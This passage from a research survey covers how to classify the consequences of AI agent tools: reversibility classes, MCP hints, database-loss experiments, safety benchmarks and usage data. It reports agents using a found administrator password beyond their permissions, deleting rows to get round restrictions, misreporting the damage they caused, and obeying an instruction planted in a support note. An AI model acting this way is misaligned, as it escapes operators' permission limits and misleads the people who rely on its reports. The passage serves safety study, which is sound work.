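Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, including every tool in R1 and R2, and left two unrated for lack of evidence about how they work. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry:

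| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

This wasn't an independent test, because Sufi co-authored the scheme and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI's proposals in batches. The comparison is close to one between two AI-assisted drafts. Waghmare and Sufi don't report a kappa for it, and they acknowledge that they never ran the three-person agreement experiment they had proposed.

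The 51% match rate also understates how well the labels match across the whole registry, because the sample contains few of the easy cases. If the match rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match.

The more worrying result is that the review nearly emptied R1, the class for restorable changes. It kept only one of the 31 R1 labels and moved one other tool into the class. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking or drawing on a pre-approved budget. If the reviewer's ratings are right, the scheme does little more than separate reading from writing, at least until operators add backups. The review moved 36 of the 148 tools from acting alone to needing approval, and moved two the other way.

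### What the reviewer and the registry disagreed about

Some of the disagreement was about whether to count outside observers. Incidental notifications don't count in the registry, so a reviewer who includes everyone who might see the change will choose a higher class.

Another difference was about who can perform the recovery. This depends on the permissions of the person the agent works for, which can't be determined from the tool's name and description. The reviewer and the registry also differed on whether to count possible failures, although the classes are supposed to describe a successful call.

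A few ratings were mistakes. For example, the AI recommended R0 for `browser_find`, which searches a web page, because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

Clearer rules could settle the questions about notifications and failures. Even with such rules, the same tool may correctly have different classes in different companies, because companies differ in who has permission to restore a file.

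Software can apply the rules consistently once someone has written them. The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks would not reveal a wrong rule.

### The hints that MCP tools already carry

Developers can attach hints to their MCP tools, which together form a crude consequence scheme. Model Context Protocol's official schema defines three that bear on the Reversibility Classes:

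| Hint | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | It may modify it | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive updates | It only adds things | True |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | It works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | True |

Waghmare and Sufi convert these hints into classes if the operator trusts the server. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other open-world tool becomes R4. In a closed domain, a tool that only adds things becomes R1 and a destructive one becomes R3.

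Hints could be compared with registry labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 of them (24.5%), with the hints giving a higher class than the registry for 85 and a lower one for 33. Most of the matches were easy cases, since 280 of the 363 were R0 tools. Of the 178 tools that the registry puts above R0, the hints gave the same class for only 47%.

If an agent must ask before any action in R2 or above, the hints and the registry labels lead to different approval requirements for 61 tools. Under the hints, the agent would ask before using 41 tools that need no approval under the registry labels. It would use the other 20 without asking, although they need approval under the registry labels. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint but are listed as irreversible in the registry. The registry labels are drafts too, so these differences don't prove that the hints are wrong.

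### Why no hint means "compensable"

The conversion never produces R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were among the differences. R2 depends on a known remedy, such as a refund, but the hints describe only what a call does, not how it could be remedied afterwards.

A better way of converting hints into categories wouldn't help, because two tools can have identical hints even when only one has effects that can be undone. Charging a customer's card and e-mailing a customer both add something and both reach an outside party. The company can refund the charge, but it can't take back an e-mail the customer has read.

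The schema contrasts "destructive" with "additive", but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the destructive hint as meaning that a tool "performs irreversible actions". A developer who follows the guide would mark the e-mail tool as destructive, while one who follows the schema might not. The open-world hint is also ambiguous. The Model Context Protocol blog notes that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine.

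Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 servers from the official registry, limited to those that users install locally through one common package system. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the figure was 41.5%. Developers seem to decide whether to add hints for a whole server at once, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none. The conversion would put every tool without hints in R4, including one that only tells the time.

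Hints also come from the party with the most reason to make a tool look safe. The schema warns clients never to base decisions about tools on hints from untrusted servers. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend themselves, avoids this problem by not letting tools declare their own tier. It computes each tool's tier from the kinds of effect the tool can have, such as writing files, using the one that is hardest to undo. Tools with the same effects therefore get the same tier, but somebody still has to judge how reversible each kind of effect is.

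### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their session guard and several other approval policies on recorded runs from two benchmarks. Of these runs, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, including 949 with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. The other 1,112 came from tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service, and contained no attacks.

The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, including the 29 that the researchers could trace to a particular action.

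| Policy | Harmful actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard, which also watches for ways that data could leave | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Overall, the guard interrupted nine more times than a rule of asking about every write, but the difference varied by setting. All 11 of its extra catches came from AgentDojo's simulation of the workplace chat service Slack. In the 21 attack-free Slack runs, it interrupted 47 times, compared with 34 under the write rule, an increase of 38%. It interrupted four fewer times than the write rule in a simulated office, and the same number of times everywhere else. The overall increase looks tiny because the total includes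 roughly a thousand customer-service runs in which the two policies behaved identically.

The guard treated web visits as possible leaks, which caused both the extra Slack interruptions and the extra catches. The researchers approved no website in advance, so every fetch triggered an approval request once the agent had read any data. When they treated web visits as ordinary reads, the 13 extra requests and the extra catches disappeared. An operator could treat web visits as possible leaks without adopting five classes.

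All these policies interrupt often. The guard would have issued a request for 22% of the agent's calls in the attack-free runs. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them removed only one request from the attack-free runs.

Nobody was there to answer the requests, so the replay can't show how many attacks a person would have refused. Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also be vulnerable to different attacks.

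### Do people agree on AI Act classes?

There seems to be no study in which several people independently classified the same systems under the final AI Act. The closest studies measure how often a system's class is unclear, or how well software's classifications match reviewed ones.

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* reported that 18% of the systems it examined were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. That first batch contained 106 systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The criteria have since changed, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

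The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applies the final law to 628 German start-ups, classifying each by its riskiest product. Reviewers couldn't classify 69 of them, or 11%. One sells battery-analysis software, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but reviewers couldn't tell from the public description whether it does. The two studies covered different systems, so the lower share of unclear cases doesn't prove that the law became clearer. The newer study also didn't consider the exemption for minor tasks, which would have required another judgement.

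Five language models voted on each product's class before two people reviewed it. For the remaining 559 start-ups, the vote matched the final label 89.6% of the time. Most of the errors were low-risk start-ups rated as high-risk (49 cases). But the reviewers saw the models' answer first and settled disagreements by discussion, so the 89.6% figure probably overstates how often people working alone would agree.

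Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire for classifying AI systems under the AI Act and tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. In the main trial, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about whether other EU product law requires an independent safety assessment. In an earlier trial with 11 people, participants had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because other EU laws define it differently. Some also considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended use.

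Each participant in the trial brought a different system, so the results can't show whether two participants would have classified the same system the same way. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier accuracy test by Hanif and colleagues, but that test used a draft of the Act.

Figures from two other studies are easy to overinterpret. Four raters in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.69, but they were sorting 87 of the Act's legal requirements, not AI systems. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), software found 88% of the high-risk cases but had more trouble separating systems with transparency duties from those with none. Its test scenarios were artificially generated, and real product descriptions are likely to be less tidy.

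### Reliability across the three sortings

| Sorting | What people classified | Result | Independent raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse consequence tiers (Stein) | Single tools | Kappa 0.7 | Yes |
| Reversibility Classes (Waghmare and Sufi) | Single tools | 75 of 148 labels matched | No |
| AI Act (appliedAI Institute) | Start-ups, by their riskiest product | 501 of 559 labels matched | No |
| Autonomy (Cihon, Stein and colleagues) | The human's role in ten applications | Agreement of 0.65 | Yes |

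These numbers don't establish a ranking, because the raters had different tasks and agreement is easier to reach with three classes than with five. The autonomy figure also comes from a setting that reviewers could look up in the code. Classifying autonomy from a news report about an incident would probably be harder.

Agreement about consequences depends more on whether single tools or whole applications are rated than on the choice of scheme. Agreement on possible actions was 0.7 for Stein's single tools, each of which has a description that people can read, but only 0.30 for the whole applications that Cihon, Stein and colleagues studied. An operator who wants a reliable consequence tier for a deployment should therefore label its tools and permissions one by one before judging the whole.

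## Experiments on what decides the size of the damage

People can agree on a tool's label and still misjudge the damage it can do. If an agent deletes a table, the company may lose its order history or only five minutes of work, depending on the backups. Researchers study which conditions matter by letting agents make mistakes in artificial systems while varying the command, the model, the permissions and the means of recovery.

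The most direct test so far, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), started from real cases in which agents had deleted companies' live data. The three researchers, who work on a database tool called LibreDB Studio, preregistered the study, recording their predictions and decision rules before collecting the results. The first part of the study involved no AI, and the second used live agents.

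### The same mistakes without a model

In the first part, a script made 22 typical mistakes in an invented shop's database, such as deleting a table or changing every row instead of one. It repeated them on four database engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite), which are the programs that store and manage the data. The researchers had marked some rows as protected and checked whether those rows survived.

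With a default account and no backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and engine permanently destroyed protected rows. With a basic backup, set up from the vendors' instructions, none did. This was an easy test for the backups, because nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. Even so, if the mistake had created a new administrator account in MySQL or MariaDB, restoring the backup did not remove it.

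The choice among these four engines hardly mattered. Only one of the 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of them had an outcome that depended on the engine. In that case, the script deleted a table inside a transaction, a group of commands that a user can cancel together, and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion final.

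Kaya and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection on the three engines that have user accounts. One was a "least-privilege" account, which could read and change rows but not delete tables or alter their structure. The other was a denylist, software that blocks commands matching dangerous patterns. The table shows how many destructive cases each prevented.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Least-privilege account | Denylist |
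|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting whole tables | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Altering a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Cleaning up the live data instead of the test data | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The denylist's perfect score on row changes is weak evidence that it works, because the same people wrote its rules and the test mistakes in the same week. The last row of the table is more informative because it shows that neither protection could distinguish a routine cleanup of test data from the same command run on live data, where it is destructive.

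### 9,468 trials with live agents

The second part used six small open-weight models, mostly Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. All ran on one laptop, and the study included no frontier models or commercial agents. Its results are therefore better evidence about databases and their settings than about how often today's best agents make mistakes.

The agents worked on nine engines. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. One of these tasks was to free disk space. Another was to remove everything from the live data except the tables on a list, which didn't include the backup copy of the orders table. Four ordinary tasks served as controls.

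A trial counted as a loss if any protected row was still missing or wrongly altered after the researchers tried the engine's own recovery methods. One lost row therefore counted as much as an empty database. The table shows the percentage of trials with such a loss. "Original rows" excludes trials that lost only the backup copy.

| Engine | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, least privilege | Original rows, default account | Original rows, least privilege |
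|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ClickHouse | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MongoDB | 6.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenSearch | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Kafka | 11.3 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Valkey | 13.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| MySQL | 15.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| SQLite | 15.5 | No user accounts | 6 | No user accounts |

With default accounts, the loss rate varied about as much between models (3.0% to 16.8%) as between engines (0% to 15.5%). It varied far more between tasks. Agents lost protected rows in 49% of trials of the task with the incomplete list, 35% of the disk-space trials and none of the trials where they only had to count cancelled orders. The researchers chose tasks with different hazards, so the wide range is unsurprising, but it makes an average loss rate depend heavily on which tasks are included.

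### What recovery and permissions changed

Cassandra's loss rate after recovery was zero because it saves a snapshot by default before it deletes or empties a table, and the researchers could restore every loss. The agents still destroyed protected rows there in 14.4% of trials, slightly more often than on PostgreSQL. On ClickHouse, recovery cut the loss rate from 15.7% to 3.9%. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, but has no documented way to undo emptying one.

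The researchers added these two recovery tests after seeing the first results. They ran the tests seconds after each mistake, but an operator who noticed a deleted ClickHouse table the next morning would be too late to recover it.

Other figures also depend on the set-up. MySQL keeps a log of changes that can sometimes be used to rebuild lost data, but the researchers had loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. On Valkey, they had put the live data in the database that every connection opens first. In 23 of the 57 losses on Valkey, an agent tried to empty the test database without first switching to it, and emptied the live one instead.

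In the preregistered results, losses fell under least privilege on six of the eight engines with user accounts. However, 215 of the 392 losses under default accounts affected only the backup copy. When Kaya and colleagues later counted only original rows, least privilege still eliminated the losses on Valkey and Kafka but made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch or ClickHouse. Even the clearer differences are uncertain, because each engine had only about a dozen independent tasks.

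The likely reason is that permissions helped where they blocked the command that caused the loss. On Valkey, agents mostly lost data by emptying whole databases, which the restricted account couldn't do. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the account could still delete rows. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, agents that weren't allowed to empty a table to save space deleted its rows instead.

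One task had the harmless purpose of summarizing recent support notes, but one note contained a planted instruction to delete all cancelled orders. Agents with default accounts lost protected rows in 16% of these trials. An agent with read-only access couldn't have carried out the instruction, which supports classifying a deployment by what its account can do.

### What happened to the seven predictions

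Three of the seven predictions passed the preregistered tests, but later analysis weakened the most interesting of them, the fourth.

| Prediction | Preregistered result | Later analysis or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The same mistake does different lasting damage on different engines | Failed: 1 of 21 mistakes differed | Engines with a built-in undo did differ in the agent trials |
| 2. Least privilege beats a denylist for some kinds of mistake | Passed for changes to table structure | The account forbids these changes by definition |
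| 3. Backups reduce permanent loss | Passed on all four engines | The test mainly confirms that the vendors' instructions work |
| 4. Attempted damage varies more between engines than between models | Passed: 4.1 times as much | On the hazard tasks, a corrected count gives 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.2 |
| 5. Restricted agents use an administrator's password that they find | Failed: 0 of 288 trials | No agent had seen the password in these trials |
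| 6. Agents often fail to report the damage accurately | Narrowly failed: 23% of damaging trials | At least 20%, mostly because the agent ran out of turns |
| 7. Agents obey planted instructions equally often on every engine | Failed | On some engines, agents rarely managed to read the instruction |

The original measure for the fourth prediction counted deletions the task required and missed some kinds of update. For permanent loss, the study found no clear difference between variation across engines and variation across models.

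The fifth prediction failed only because the task built to test it didn't work. In other tasks, restricted agents saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a requested change that their own account couldn't make. If an agent can read a password, its actual action space includes the actions that password allows, whatever permissions the operator has written down.

Kaya and colleagues report all these corrections, which makes the study more credible than its mixed record of predictions might suggest. They planned a human check of the scoring but didn't report it, because they hadn't documented it well enough. The main outcome comes from comparing the data before and after each trial, so it depends less on judgement than the measures of attempts and reports do.

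### When an undo destroys later work

Kaya and colleagues restored data before anyone else had touched it. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery after a colleague had made further changes. Their experiment with text files works like this:

1. At 9:00, the software saves a copy of a supplier file, and an agent then puts the wrong payment terms in the first paragraph.
2. At 10:00, a colleague corrects the supplier's phone number in the second paragraph.
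3. At 11:00, somebody notices the wrong terms and restores the 9:00 copy.

The file is now identical to the original, so a test that compares the two would count the recovery as a success even though the colleague's correction is gone.

In tests with four versions of a file, restoring the old copy erased the later work every time. A more careful procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. If the agent and a colleague had edited separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. If they had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to sort out.

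In Git, the standard undo command worked after an ordinary commit, which records a new version. But if a colleague had committed in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work was recoverable, but only if somebody noticed. The undo also failed to restore everything when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work.

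In SQLite, the researchers could undo a change to a row if they had saved the old value, even after a colleague had edited a different row. If the colleague had changed the same row, a safety condition stopped the undo and kept the newer value.

Browsers gave different results for the same action. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it through the browser's own restore function:

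| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Restored | Restored | Lost |
| Text box that saved every change on the computer | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Editor for formatted text, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The researchers used Safari through its normal interface but controlled the other two browsers with automation software, so the browser may not be the only reason for the difference. All these trials used a few invented files and drafts, so they show that an undo can fail in these ways, but not how often it does in practice.

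### Benchmarks that check what the agent changed

Early safety tests for agents were less focused on lasting effects. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate the tools, so no real command ran. AgentDojo (2024) used simulated applications that keep track of changes, but it mainly tested whether agents obey planted instructions. Newer benchmarks check the files or records an agent leaves behind.

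In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 programming tasks in sealed-off project folders. They counted a violation if the agent ran or recommended a harmful command, or left the project in a harmful state. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest at 84.7%. These rates exclude runs in which the model failed to do the task or refused without good reason, so being incapable doesn't lower a model's rate. Newer models have since replaced all three.

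The rate was highest, at 82.5%, in tasks where a project file warned against the requested action. It was about 70% when the files contained an attacker's instructions and 68% when there was no attacker but the agent could take a dangerous shortcut. So agents often fail to notice the facts that make a routine command dangerous.

More recent agents still cause harmful side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a November test of coding agents on harmless requests, frontier agents completed over 95% of the tasks on average but completed only 37% without causing harm.

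*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office work in imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services. The researchers compared the records before and after each of 7,224 trials. With full instructions and the same agent software, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate rose from 23% to 33% when the researchers switched its agent software.

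Without instructions for using the services, the models caused harm in at most 4% of trials, but they also completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. An agent that can't work out how to send an e-mail won't leak anything that way, so a low harm rate may mean only that the agent can't do its tasks well. It could become more dangerous as soon as someone gives it better instructions.

These results are consistent with the model having a large effect. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tested 51 combinations of models and agent software, also found that equally competent agents differed markedly in safety. But a violation rate only measures how often violations occur, so it doesn't show how severe they are.

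The order of an agent's actions can also affect how much damage they do. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes frontier models that cancelled a customer's flight before looking for another, found none, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. The same cancellation would have been harmless after a successful search.

Most of this research does not study recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that two well-known benchmarks with lasting state check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could undo a wrong one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) comes closer to a consequence tier by grading attacks in AgentDojo on reversibility, effects on other parties and gains in access. Three language models acting as judges agreed closely with its rule-based grades (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that software can apply such grades consistently,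 but the grades describe actions, and nobody measured any loss.

### One command, several tiers

The experiments give the same command very different consequences in different deployments:

| Command | Less damaging case | More damaging case |
|---|---|---|
| Empty a table | Cassandra has saved a snapshot | ClickHouse has no built-in way to restore it |
| Delete a table | ClickHouse, within eight minutes | PostgreSQL without a backup |
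| Empty the current Valkey database | The agent has switched to the test data | The agent is still in the live data |
| Reset a database | A developer's own copy | The database that customers use |
| Close a browser tab | The page has saved the draft | The draft exists only in the open tab |

A label based on the tool alone is therefore incomplete. The tier has to reflect which data the command affects, as well as the backups and permissions that the Reversibility Classes cover, and it may need a time limit. A deleted ClickHouse table can be restored at first but not eight minutes later, even though the tool and command are the same.

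Earlier steps in a task can matter just as much. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end in the same action, but the action breaks company policy in only one of them. For example, uploading a draft advertisement is normally fine, but not if an earlier step added confidential prices to it. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations, while one that also reconstructed what had happened before caught 96%.

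The researchers chose violations that no single action would reveal, so the 9% is partly a result of the design. But when they applied the same method to the logs of a real company's marketing agent, the additional information still raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 tasks, likewise starts from the observation that unintended damage depends on the state of the system as well as the wording of the request.

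Labels on tools are still useful as a starting point. A tool that can only read a database can't delete a table in any deployment. For tools that can write, Reversibility Classes starts with a high class and lowers it once recovery is tested, which still makes sense. But the test should include a change a colleague makes after the tool's own, since an undo that works on an untouched copy may fail on a shared one.

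### Why simulated losses are not real loss rates

A benchmark's harm rate depends on how many hazards its designers include. In the database study, agents with default accounts lost protected rows in 15% of the trials that contained a hazard. At that rate, 100,000 real tasks would produce 1,500 losses if one task in ten contained a similar hazard, but only 15 if one in a thousand did. None of these experiments measured how common such hazards are in real work. Li and colleagues say that they designed their safety tasks to provoke violations and that rates in ordinary work could differ.

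Severity is even harder to simulate. An invented shop has no customers who miss a delivery, so a simulation can't show whether losing 10,000 rows of data would be harmless or would close a real business. Simulations also leave out much of what limits or worsens real damage, such as a colleague who notices the problem within a minute or a faulty backup that nobody has tested for a year. Hu and colleagues note that their sandboxes don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, multi-user systems or long-running services.

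Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold outside it than the rates it measures. Cassandra saves a snapshot before deleting a table whether a small model or a frontier model gives the command. But to estimate how much damage those snapshots prevent in a year, an operator also needs to know how often agents delete tables by mistake, which only records of real use can show.

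## Measurements of what deployed agents do

Two studies from early 2026 come closest to such records. One samples tool calls made by customers' agents, and the other tracks the tools that developers publish and download. Neither measures harm, so they can supply only the denominator of a harm rate.

### Scoring a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own software. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant it could do substantial harm, so the score is closer to severity than to expected harm. Low autonomy meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant it seemed to be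 operating independently.

| Claude's judgement | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The action is irreversible, such as an e-mail to a customer | 0.8% |
| A human is involved in some way | 73% |
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| The work is software engineering | Nearly 50% |

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the calls, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Actual involvement could still exceed them, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later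 in software that Anthropic can't see.

### What the 0.8% can and can't measure

The 0.8% is the closest thing to an exposure figure for the top rung of the ladder. If irreversible calls caused 8% of the harm in the same traffic, their lift would be 10, but nobody has published a count of that harm.

The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%, which is the share of calls. If an agent makes 50 calls per task, it would average 0.4 irreversible calls per task. As many as 40% of tasks might then include one, or very few might if a handful of agents send most of the e-mail. Anthropic can't determine the share of tasks because it has no reliable way to link API calls into sessions. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, such as coding agents that edit the same file repeatedly.

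The separate percentages also don't show how many irreversible actions went ahead without human involvement. The sample contains about 8,000 irreversible calls and about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement. Based on those totals alone, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to about 8,000 calls.

The Reversibility Classes registry classifies 21% of its tools as irreversible, well above 0.8%. Much of the gap probably arises because agents read far more often than they send or delete. The definitions may also differ, since the registry counts any deliberate disclosure to an outsider as irreversible.

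### Risk scores that don't follow the ladder

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. The table shows seven of the clusters that Anthropic lists as especially high in risk or autonomy, with each one's probable rung on the ladder of actions.

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy | Probable rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2: someone can move them back |
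| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1: it only reads |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2: if the old version is still available |
| Responding to fires and giving safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1: if it only gives information |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | 3: it is a financial action |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 | 3: if anyone invited is an outsider |
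| Checking whether systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 | 1: it only reads |

Showing medical records and giving fire-safety information both score well above trading, although the ladder would put them two rungs below it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because Claude could consider how sensitive the data was and what depended on the answer, neither of which is part of the ladder. These clusters are extremes, so they can't show how well scores and rungs match across all traffic.

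The average risk score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading is harder to defend, because a bad trade can lose money in seconds and the other side has no duty to reverse it. The score may be low because some of the trading was simulated. Anthropic has no way to tell whether an order was really executed. Averaging may also have lowered the score and hidden the calls an operator would worry about. In a hypothetical cluster where 80 of every 100 calls only check prices, at a risk of 1, and the other 20 place trades, at a risk of 7, the average is 2.2.

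Claude also had no fixed criteria for each score. Anthropic chose this so that Claude could notice considerations nobody had foreseen. It recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements, but here the comparison itself looks wrong.

Risk was mostly low across the clusters, while autonomy varied widely, and few clusters scored high on both. The riskiest cluster in the published list, with a score of 6.0, involved hiding code that steals access keys. Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy but would remove rare and dangerous uses from the data.

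### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
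| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the product probably never reach 750 sessions. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them, the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

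This pattern makes it hard to assign a product a single autonomy level. Someone who approves everything automatically looks like an observer, the user's role at L5. If the same person interrupts to redirect the work, their role is closer to a consultant's, at L3. The level may shift several times in an afternoon even though the product and its tools haven't changed.

Watching an agent can replace approving its actions only if the user can still undo them. A user who notices Claude rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a database, stopping it a few seconds later doesn't help. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence supports this for ordinary programming, where people can test and compare the results before releasing them,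 but is much weaker for payments.

On the public API, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification, which in Claude Code it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

### From reading tools to acting tools

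Stein measured what agents could do rather than what they did. His dataset contains 177,436 MCP tools from 19,388 servers that developers had published by February 2026. He classifies each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and as narrow or general according to the environment it works in.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
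| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove most of the increase.

Stein uses downloads as a proxy for use, but a download shows only that someone installed a server, not how often an agent called its tools. An agent that starts every job on a fresh virtual machine may install the same server each time, while a remotely hosted server needs no download at all. Download data also exists for only 3,854 of the servers.

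Since the data doesn't distinguish between tools on the same server, Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on it. If a server has two tools that read files and eight that change them, each download counts as 80% action and 20% perception, even if the agent only reads. The rise to 65% may therefore partly reflect which tools developers bundle together. In addition, 13 servers account for 79% of the downloads from NPM, one of the two package registries he used, so misclassifying a few of them could shift the totals.

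Downloads probably overstate programmers' share of agent use. Servers for software and IT work make up 90% of downloads, but about 80% of the uses recorded by Smithery, a platform that also hosts servers remotely. In Anthropic's sample, software engineering accounts for only half of the calls. The trend towards action tools is more believable than the exact percentage.

### Stakes borrowed from occupations

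Tools in the action class have very different stakes. To estimate those stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. The department asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores above 75 counted as high stakes, and 50 to 75 as medium.

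Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with far more action tools than expected from its stakes. But an occupation's stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools it has.

The stakes of a job are also a poor guide to the stakes of a tool used in it. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the work. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A job's rating can also understate a tool's stakes. Systems administration is rated medium-stakes overall, but a systems administrator can delete a company's backups.

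Both studies suggest that whether a tool changes anything is a separate question from how much is at stake. Reading a patient's records changes nothing but has high stakes, while editing a scratch file makes a change that may not matter to anyone. A single scale has to combine the two, which explains some of its odd rankings.

### Watching payment tools spread

Stein worked with the Bank of England to test whether public tools could give regulators early notice of agents that move money. He graded servers from 0 to 4:

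| Grade | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show payment information |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as PayPal |
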